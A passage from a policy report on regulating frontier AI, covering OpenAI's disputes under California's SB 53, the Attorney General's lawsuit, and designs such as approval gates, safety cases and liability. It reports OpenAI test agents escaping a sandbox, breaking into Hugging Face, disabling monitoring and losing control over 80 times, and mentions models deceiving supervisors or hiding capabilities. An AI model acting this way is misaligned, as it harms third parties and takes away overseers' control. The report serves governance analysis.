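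OpenAI's framework commits the company to putting safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, as Fortune (2026) noted at the launch. Most of these safeguards protect against theft and misuse, but some protect against the possibility that the model itself will deceive its supervisors, hide its capabilities or sabotage safety research. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against the model itself and had therefore violated SB 53.

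OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards because they applied only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

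OpenAI was cautious about hacking but not about autonomy. It treated the model as dangerous at hacking because it couldn't rule the danger out. It admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies, but it treated the absence of a positive result as good enough. If it had thought there was a 30% chance that the model had each ability, it would have applied the safeguards required for hacking ability alone and skipped those required only if the model is also autonomous.

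The Midas Project argued that an older and weaker OpenAI model already scored higher than any other model on tests of autonomous work. The best model available may still fall short of a threshold, so this doesn't show that one was reached. But a developer that can't measure the condition for switching on a safeguard has little basis for saying that the condition hasn't been met.

Effort and good faith would probably not decide a case like this under SB 53, which excuses honest statements but not breaches of a framework. The result would depend on whether a court accepted OpenAI's reading of an unclear sentence, under which the company complied, or the Midas Project's, under which it didn't. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write clearly. If they deferred to the developer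 instead, it could benefit from vagueness both when it writes the rule and when it interprets it.

OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending its framework before the release and publishing its reasons. Instead, the public first learned of OpenAI's narrower reading of the clause from a document released with the model, when OpenAI was already relying on that reading. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing", given how little SB 53 requires.

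No court or regulator has publicly said which reading is right. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### What outsiders can check

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. In it, the company promises to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control). OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing tiers for any of them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

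OpenAI again said it was "confident" of its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for hacking. It said the Governance Framework explains how these practices align with the law.

That answer is reasonable if the new tiers would only have renamed the old ratings. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so OpenAI had no old rating to rename in that category. OpenAI's agents had demonstrated that danger in July.

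This accusation is much easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can look for four numbers in a model's system card, while very few people can say whether a model has long-range autonomy. Compliance with a published procedure is easier to check than a result, though following the procedure doesn't make a model safe. Even if California proved one violation for each of the three releases and imposed the maximum fine every time, OpenAI would owe only $3m.

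In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score the sixteen companies that had signed up. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For the security of model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

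A company that scored zero there may still have protected its weights, since it may have had good reasons not to describe its security measures. But the public couldn't distinguish a company that had worked hard on security from one that had done nothing. OpenAI's first place is also a reason to be cautious about such scores, because less than a year later its agents were breaking into other people's computers.

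### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a release because the model had not met a standard. It had planned to offer GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, according to Reuters.

Holding back the model was easier for OpenAI than stopping car sales would have been for Chrysler in 1975. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. It also had special reasons for caution, because critics were accusing it of breaking its promises and California was investigating it. The decision shows that a leading developer can hold back a model it has already built. It is weaker evidence that one would do so without such scrutiny, or while a rival had the better product.

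Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced the decision either. The company ran the tests and decided what counted as reliable, and it would have faced no obvious legal obstacle to accepting "most of the time" as good enough.

Shelving a public release also doesn't stop a company from using or testing the model internally. OpenAI's most serious failure of the year involved an unreleased model it was testing.

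### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, so that the results would be accurate. Agents running on these models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and later published technical and independent reports on it.

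The attack revived the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said in February that its extra safeguards applied to models with both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy. The agents in July had reportedly worked alone for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. Under OpenAI's interpretation, at least one of the models behind the attack should probably have had them. That doesn't show that safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex would have prevented the attack, which came from different models five months later.

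Several safety experts also thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had reached the threshold on a plain reading, but he admitted the phrase about severity left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been among the most serious. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it was conducting a thorough review.

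A Critical rating is supposed to halt further development. But under OpenAI's framework, the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model. On a literal reading, OpenAI could end it by writing a good plan. A halt that lasted until the safeguards worked would be a gate in the full sense, while this one is closer to a rule about procedure. (The framework's separate requirement to have adequate safeguards during development would still apply, subject to the company's own view of what is adequate.)

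On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were getting out and misusing other people's systems, and that it assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while breaking its own internal policies. He also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

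Bonta writes that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from the company's own reports to his office and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many if, as the state alleges, OpenAI has not given it the details.

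### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to understand and address such behaviour. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says it has published reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

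These efforts came after the attack. They may show that OpenAI is now less dangerous, which would give a court less reason to order changes, but they are weak evidence of whether it took reasonable care beforehand. The state's allegation about ignored warnings concerns that earlier period, and OpenAI didn't address it in detail in its public reply.

Openness is harder to judge, because both sides could be partly right. OpenAI has published a good deal about the attack on Hugging Face, but it may still have withheld details of the other incidents. Bonta also uses the company's own disclosures against it. He cites its October report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring, and its research from a month later suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging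 Face Hack* (2026). That is fair in a lawsuit about public danger. But if every honest disclosure is used against the company that made it and silence is not penalised, other developers will learn to disclose less.

The argument that every laboratory has the same problem relies on customary care, a standard that judges a developer by the usual practice of its industry. The argument would have some merit if OpenAI had contained its agents as well as anyone knew how. It is much weaker if the whole industry ran tests that nobody could contain, because every developer could have chosen not to run them.

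### What California has to prove

Bonta has brought two claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI meant any harm, but they treat fault and effort differently:

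| Allegation | What the state would have to prove | Where OpenAI's efforts could count |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice: misleading statements about safety | The statements were likely to deceive the public, whether or not OpenAI believed them | In the remedy |
| Unfair practice: unsafe testing | On one common test, the harm outweighed the reasons for the practice | In that comparison, and in the remedy |
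| Unlawful practice: entering other people's systems | OpenAI broke another law, with whatever intent that law requires | Depends on the other law |
| Public nuisance: endangering the public | OpenAI helped to create a substantial and unreasonable danger | In deciding what was unreasonable, and in the remedy |

The claim about misleading statements is the strictest. If OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under constant oversight when it hadn't, honestly believing the statement would be no defence. SB 53 is less strict on this point because it excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

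The claim about entering other people's systems may be the hardest to prove. If the state relies on California's computer crime law, it would have to show that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed a system without permission. OpenAI could reply that nobody at the company knew. A court would then have to decide whether an agent's awareness of what it was doing counts as the company's knowledge, and there is very little precedent on that question.

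The most useful precedent for public nuisance is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017). A California appeal court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. This may explain why Bonta emphasizes what OpenAI knew. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". But knowing about a danger doesn't make a developer careless, since it could fully understand the risk and still work hard to contain it.

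A hard-working developer would do better to argue about whether the danger was unreasonable. California says that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. That comparison almost guarantees that the state wins, because the only benefit of testing unsafely is the time and money it saves. OpenAI would prefer to compare the harm with the large value of testing its models' hacking abilities at all. A developer that doesn't measure those abilities can't know which safeguards it needs, and a test with the filters on would have underestimated the abilities.

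Which comparison is better depends on whether OpenAI could have run a similar test with proper containment and monitoring. If it could have, the state's comparison is right. If nobody knew how to do that, the court would have to choose between the test and no test, and OpenAI's efforts to contain its agents would no longer settle the matter. OpenAI would have to show that the information was worth the remaining danger to people who had never agreed to take part.

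Effort matters more clearly when a court decides the remedy. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that a business can't defeat an unfair-competition claim over unlawful conduct by arguing that liability would be unfair to it, but that a judge may consider fairness when choosing what to order. When setting a civil penalty, a judge must also consider how serious and persistent the violations were and whether they were wilful. A company that honestly tried to prevent them should therefore pay less.

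The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe up to $200,000. If it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

An injunction would probably matter more than the fines. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* explains that the injunction would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. Its effect would depend largely on its wording. If a judge ordered OpenAI to install a specified monitoring system, the company could comply and still lose control of its agents again. If the judge instead banned dangerous tests from which agents could reach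 the internet, OpenAI would have to stop testing whenever it couldn't guarantee that the agents couldn't get online, however hard it had tried. A judge may hesitate to impose such a ban while OpenAI's competitors don't face one.

### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance, but not SB 53, the law California wrote for frontier developers. The first big case about a frontier developer's safety failures is therefore not a straightforward test of that law. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, since breaking another statute can count as an unlawful business practice.

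SB 53 does not fit this case well. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but KQED found that this covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The requirement that developers follow their own frameworks is more promising, but it applies to published frameworks, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its *internal* policies. A company can break a promise that appears only in an internal document without violating SB 53, though it may mislead the public if it claims to be keeping that promise. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

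Under the older laws, Bonta can also seek more than a fine, and he does not have to argue over what a framework means. Their disadvantage is vagueness of the kind Calfee and Craswell analysed, since no developer can know how much danger to the public counts as unreasonable until a court rules.

California Attorney General Bonta had already tried to influence OpenAI's safety practices by negotiation. In October 2025, he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* that his office had won concessions from the company during its restructuring, including that "safety will be prioritized". This was a rather loose promise of effort. Thirteen months later, he accused OpenAI of putting growth first.

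No court has ruled on either of Bonta's claims. According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, he repeated in his newsletter in the week after he filed the suit that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", but he announced no new claim.

Four advocacy groups have made a broader argument under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) targets Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The groups allege that the companies have no reliable method of controlling their systems and know it. OpenAI cites the difficulty of the problem as a reason for patience, but the groups treat it as the reason a court should intervene, since a company that can't yet make its product safe can still decide not to build the next one.

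## Designs that credit effort without accepting an unmet standard

Bonta sued OpenAI four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A law can also apply earlier, by forbidding developers to release a model until they have proved it is safe enough. Scholars call this approval regulation, and the United States already uses it for new drugs and aircraft.

### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier models through a process adapted from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission to start any training run above a high computing threshold. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them.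 If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could release the model and which safeguards to maintain.

The developer whose safeguards let through 12 attacks in 1,000, when the limit is 1, would not receive that document, no matter how long it had worked on them.

Developers could present their evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it isn't. The argument has to be about the outcome, so its conclusion can't be that the developer tested the model with the best available methods. Nor can a developer rely on having followed its own safety framework, as it can under SB 53, because it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

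In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. Nobody could show from experience that the risk is lower, since 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. The developer's safety case has to argue from things the developer can test, such as whether the model can help with the hardest step in making a weapon, and any part of that argument may be wrong. Critics say that safety cases are so hard to write and review well that they give false assurance, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft did. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

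Putting the burden of proof on the developer also makes a numerical limit harder to meet than it looks. Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts that all fail. A model with a true rate of 0.5 in 1,000, half what the law allows, has only a 22% chance of passing that test. If testers instead make 30,000 attempts and allow up to 20 to succeed, the same model passes 92% of the time, while one exactly at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time. Ten times as much testing is affordable if software makes the attempts, but not if a biologist has to judge every answer.

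*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record as a reason for optimism. When it came out, only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Aircraft regulators also had decades of crashes to learn from before they wrote their current requirements. For AI, *Certified Safe* lists five serious obstacles, including the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

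A regulator also needs a deadline. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object. In 1962 it extended this to 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published a fictional account of an AI company under its proposed federal rules. The company gives 45 days' notice before using a new model, and federal evaluators have 30 days to test it. If they find nothing and have no good reason for more time, the company may proceed. "A gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold," ARI argues. A deadline is fair to the developer, but it shifts part of the burden of proof back to the government, because the model is approved by default if an understaffed regulator finds nothing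 in 30 days.

The political objection is that legislators rarely pass such laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. But the federal government has held models back without a law. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the executive order issued that month only asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. A developer that may face a hold anyway has some reason to prefer one with published criteria and a deadline.

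### Principles that become rules

An approval regime needs a standard, and for many risks nobody yet knows what number to set. For that reason, Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles. They list seven assumptions behind their advice, including that safety practices are still at an early stage and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if the assumptions are wrong.

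These assumptions hold better for some risks than for others. Developers have run classifiers against biological misuse for well over a year, and testers can count the attacks that get through, so a regulator could already set a limit on that number. Setting a limit for loss of control would be much harder.

ARI's fictional account shows how a principle might become a rule. Federal evaluators with better tools than a company's own testers find that its model is more capable at hacking than the company had thought. The regulator then makes a minimum testing method compulsory for all developers and gives them 60 days to revise their frameworks. A regulator could do the same for misuse safeguards. If the law at first required only "adequate" safeguards, evaluators might find that attacks succeed 50 times in 1,000 at one developer, 12 at another and 8 at a third. The regulator would then know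 enough to replace "adequate" with a maximum success rate for attacks.

The regulator could set the limit at 1 in 1,000 even though the best developer's rate is 8 in 1,000. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the blueprint behind the fictional account, the minimum standard takes into account what developers have shown to be feasible but can be stricter than that.

Until the regulator sets a numeric limit, the principle is only as strict as the regulator chooses to make it, and a regulator that is short of staff or wants to avoid a fight may never set one. A statute could prevent this by setting a date by which the regulator must either publish a limit or explain why it can't.

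O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest instead that a rule take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This suits rules whose main cost is testing and paperwork, but it suits misuse safeguards poorly. Cheaper paperwork doesn't make a weak safeguard stronger, and people need protection from a dangerous model even when compliance is expensive.

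Rising standards can also discourage progress. A developer that reduces its rate from 8 to 2 in 1,000 shows the regulator that 2 is possible, and may soon have to meet that limit on every model. It could avoid this by not disclosing the improvement. However, its rivals would have to meet the new limit too, and they don't have the better safeguard yet, so the developer may welcome the stricter rule, especially if outside evaluators would have discovered its real rate anyway.

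### Certificates in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over injuries caused by customers' misuse of their models.

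Ball points out that nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines. He thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology, and that holding developers responsible for everything people do with it would be like blaming them for the misdeeds of civilisation. He also distrusts courts to set safety standards. Judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI and rule only on the cases that reach them, and about half the money awarded in American injury cases goes to lawyers and other costs instead of victims.

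The scheme replaces a vague duty of care with requirements that a developer can know in advance, which reduces the uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell analysed. But the certifier then decides how much care is enough. If it accepts safeguards that let through 12 attacks in 1,000, a victim can't ask a court to decide that the developer should have done better. The developer also gains no further legal protection from a stronger safeguard. The same is true under a negligence rule with a low standard of care, but here the developer may be able to choose who sets the standard.

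Ball wants several certifiers to compete, including on cost. He includes measures to prevent a race to the bottom, but competition for clients made Gujarat's auditors lenient. Checking a developer's documents costs a certifier far less than hiring skilled attackers, so the cheapest certificate will probably be based mainly on a document review.

The protection covers only misuse by customers. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people, so the attack on Hugging Face would fall outside the protection. Lawmakers could narrow it further by letting a certificate lapse when testers find a new way past the safeguards. The developer would then have to fix the problem to regain protection.

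ARI rejects the bargain. Under its blueprint, a developer that passes an examination gets no immunity, no safe harbour and not even a presumption in its favour. Ball's best reply is that a voluntary scheme has to offer something, or no developer will join. A compulsory scheme such as ARI's doesn't need to offer developers an incentive to take part.

### Paying for harm regardless of care

By contrast, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, criticised the bill's good-faith clause because it made public safety depend on whether a developer's mistake about its model was reasonable. He would make developers pay for the harm their models cause, whatever precautions they took. Since nobody knows how to make these systems safe, a developer can follow every recognised practice and still release something dangerous. A court would also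 struggle to fault the developer for not using a better safeguard if nobody had invented one yet.

In negligence cases, courts also tend not to consider whether a model should have been released at all. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this with a driver who runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a big car. Similarly, it would ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, even if the sensible course would have been to wait.

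The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model law that imposes strict liability. Under its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer is liable if its model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the model was defective. Developers can't defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller companies. A developer that publishes a model's weights remains liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it.

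Strict liability removes the effort defence, but the developer at 12 in 1,000 can still release its model if it is willing to take the risk, and as Shavell showed, a company can't lose more than it owns. To address this, Weil would require developers of dangerous models to buy liability insurance, which would bring in an insurer with its own reasons to be cautious. Courts would also award punitive damages for near misses. If a model caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as the harm it did.

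The second idea works only if near misses are common. Suppose a developer can pay at most $500m and its model risks a $10bn disaster. Its expected payments would match the expected harm only if there were at least 20 near misses for every disaster and it paid $500m for each. With only 10, the developer would ignore half of the harm. Weil accepts this limit and says society may need FDA-style approval if near misses turn out to be rare. The Future of Life Institute's thresholds are also too high to cover most near misses. An incident that killed ten people but nearly killed thousands would not trigger its strict liability.

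Weil argues that strict liability won't block worthwhile innovation, because a model that does more good than harm should be profitable even if its developer pays for the harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a qualified defence of negligence, partly because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so a valuable model may not be profitable. In the earlier example, strong safeguards cost $30m and left $10m of expected harm. Suppose the developer earns $35m from the release, and other people gain a further $20m because the model helps them find flaws in their software. The release should go ahead, because it is worth $55m and costs society $40m. A developer that had to pay the whole $40m would cancel it, but under negligence a developer that took proper care would pay only the $30m for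 safeguards, and would release the model.

This is a good objection, though a government could also answer it by paying for the wider benefits. It is weaker for a model whose main additional effect is to help people attack others, since there is little wider benefit to weigh against the harm.

Ramakrishnan would make it easier to hold developers liable for negligence. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or clearly fell short of the safety people could expect, a jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. In a stricter version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. Either rule would help people whose computers were broken into by an AI agent, because the developer holds the evidence about how the agent was trained and monitored.

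Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new risks. The log with 12 successful attacks in it would help a plaintiff's lawyer as much as it helps engineers. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse", and calls for government or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. So although he and Weil disagree about who should pay after a disaster, neither thinks liability is enough on its own.

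### Checking the developer's work

ARI divides the checking into compliance assurance, which determines whether the developer followed its published framework, and adequacy assurance, which determines whether that framework meets the government's minimum standard. A developer that promised to keep successful attacks below 15 in 1,000 and achieved 12 would pass the first check but fail the second if the federal limit were 1 in 1,000.

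At first, the government would both check compliance and judge adequacy. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and their findings would be reviewed if they differed markedly. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, much as in the Gujarat reform. ARI also opposes legal immunity for verifiers once the public depends on their work, because immunity would leave a careless verifier with little to lose.

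Most importantly, if the developer thinks its safeguards are adequate and the examiners don't, ARI would have development or deployment stop until they settle the dispute. OpenAI did the reverse when it released GPT-5.3-Codex under its own reading of a sentence it later called ambiguous.

ARI gives good faith a small and sensible role. It protects a developer that finds and corrects an error in its own filings, and no developer pays a penalty merely for disclosing the truth. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern about discouraging investigation, although a private plaintiff could still use the developer's findings against it.

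All this requires the government to hire people who can test frontier models as well as the developers can. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. But OpenAI wants federal evaluators to recommend safeguards without the power to block a release. A developer could then learn from them that 12 attacks in 1,000 succeed and still release the model. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* at least combines independent audits with serious penalties for material non-compliance.

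In ARI's fictional account, examiners work inside the company all year, and the dispute over its safeguards "never becomes public". Keeping disputes private may make the company more cooperative, but then nobody else can tell whether the examiners enforced the standard or gave way. ARI would rotate the examiners and restrict moves between their teams and the companies. Publishing the outcome of each dispute, without details that would help an attacker, would add further protection.

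### Separating the release from the penalty

These proposals can be combined so that a model may proceed if and only if it meets the standard, and effort affects only the penalty. Some parts of this design come from published sources, and others are inferences from the cases above.

Under ARI's proposal, the regulator sets the limit, outsiders check the developer's evidence, and deployment stops until any disagreement is resolved. The developer could submit its evidence in a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. The EU's AI Act already partly separates effort from whether the standard is met, since fines depend on fault but requests to withdraw a model don't. Making that separation a general rule, with a binding block on deployment instead of a request, is this report's inference.

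A developer that misses the limit and holds its model back has done nothing wrong and pays no penalty. The penalty matters when a developer releases a model that it should have held back. In the earlier example, a software fault hid the 12 successful attacks, and the developer honestly believed that its model had passed. The developer must withdraw the model as soon as anyone discovers the error. It pays little or no fine if it had checked its software properly, but a large one if it had ignored warnings. Either way, it might also have to give up what it earned from the model in the meantime, so that it doesn't profit from its mistakes.

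The exception clause is also an inference, mainly from the one-year suspension that Congress allowed carmakers in 1970. A developer that can't meet the limit may apply for an exception, but someone else must grant it. The regulator publishes the exception and the reasons for it. The exception expires after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and renewing it requires new evidence. The developer must also install substitute safeguards that bring the risk to roughly the level the limit was meant to ensure.

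A substitute safeguard may have to be much stronger to make up for an unmet standard. Suppose an attacker needs five dangerous answers to build a weapon, and each attempt has a 2% chance of getting his account closed. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, his chance of getting all five before he loses the account is about 1 in 4 million. If 12 in 1,000 succeed, it is about 1 in 135. To bring his chance back to 1 in 4 million, the developer would have to close his account on 24% of attempts, twelve times as often.

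Even that works only if he can't easily open more accounts. He would go through about 100 accounts to collect five answers whether the developer met the limit or used the substitute, but with the substitute he would need only around 420 attempts instead of 5,000. The developer would have to add identity checks strict enough to make 100 accounts hard to get. A developer's assurance that it "monitors for misuse" is not nearly enough to justify an exception.

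Temporary exceptions can't apply to models whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall the copies when the exception expires.

Repeated renewal of an exception is the main danger, as it was with the carmakers' deadline. A statute could cap the number of renewals, or require the regulator to tighten the terms each time. Publicity also makes it easier for attackers to learn that a safeguard is weak. The regulator could publish the exception's length and terms while keeping the successful attacks secret.

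### The same model under three regimes

Under an effort defence, the developer at 12 in 1,000 can release its model and explain itself later. A strict gate stops it completely. The combined design also stops the general release but leaves room for a limited one:

| | Effort defence | Strict gate | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to release | The developer. A regulator or court may review its care afterwards. | The regulator, by comparing the test results with the limit | The regulator, in the same way. Only the regulator can grant an exception. |
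| What the developer releases | The full model, with 12 attacks in 1,000 succeeding | Nothing until fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeed | Nothing to the general public. Vetted laboratories may get access for 90 days, with substitute safeguards. |
| What a year of honest work earns | Freedom from liability | Nothing | A lower fine if the model gets out by mistake |
| Who bears the remaining risk | The public | The public bears what remains below the limit. The developer and its customers bear the cost of waiting. | The same, plus a small risk from any exception. The developer stays liable for harm it causes, as far as it can pay. |

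The one real attraction of the effort defence is that people get the model's benefits straight away. If the model could speed up vaccine research, a year's delay might lead to more deaths. The combined design preserves some of that benefit by letting laboratories apply for access, but applying would take time and the public would not get the model at all.

Conditions on public release alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. ARI counts internal use as deployment, and the combined design would have to do the same. It would also need different conditions for testing, since a developer can't show that a model is safe enough without running it.

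### When the standard is wrong or out of reach

Sometimes the test is flawed. Suppose experts re-examine the 12 successful attacks and find that 9 produced only information from an ordinary textbook. The regulator should correct the test for every developer and score the model again. Its failure rate falls to 3 in 1,000, which is still above the limit, so the developer has to wait. A developer making this correction alone would be tempted to look for harmless answers among the successful attacks but not for dangerous answers among the failed attacks, so outside experts should examine a sample of both.

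The limit itself may also be too strict. ARI's blueprint makes this hard to fix, because the regulator may relax a technical requirement only if the public keeps at least the margin of safety set in the previous cycle. That prevents backsliding, but if the first margin was needlessly wide, it can't be corrected until the regime expires after nine years. It would be better to let the regulator lower a margin after a public hearing, on evidence that the original risk estimate was wrong. A developer's failure to meet the limit would not count as such evidence.

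A standard can also be correct but impossible to meet. A regulator should not take the developer's word for this, and could require an independent scientific study, as Congress did with the carmakers. Evaluators who test every developer's models would know whether a rival had already met the standard.

If the scientists agree that no one can get below 12 in 1,000 this year, the developer is blameless, but the model is just as dangerous. If the limit came from a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, the fact that nobody can meet it is a reason to wait. Going ahead may still be justified when waiting is itself dangerous, for example if defenders urgently need the model to repair software that criminals are already attacking. The regulator should then state openly that the exception accepts more risk than the limit allows, allow access only for the people who need the model,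 and set an end date.

If the benefits would justify a general release at 12 in 1,000, the regulator should raise the limit for everyone, because it would then have to defend the new limit in public. A series of private exceptions would raise the limit in practice without anyone having to defend it.

A limit can be too lenient as well. A model may meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 and still give far more dangerous answers than anyone expected when the regulator set it. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could stop such a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The developer would deserve no punishment, having complied with every rule, but would still have to switch the model off.
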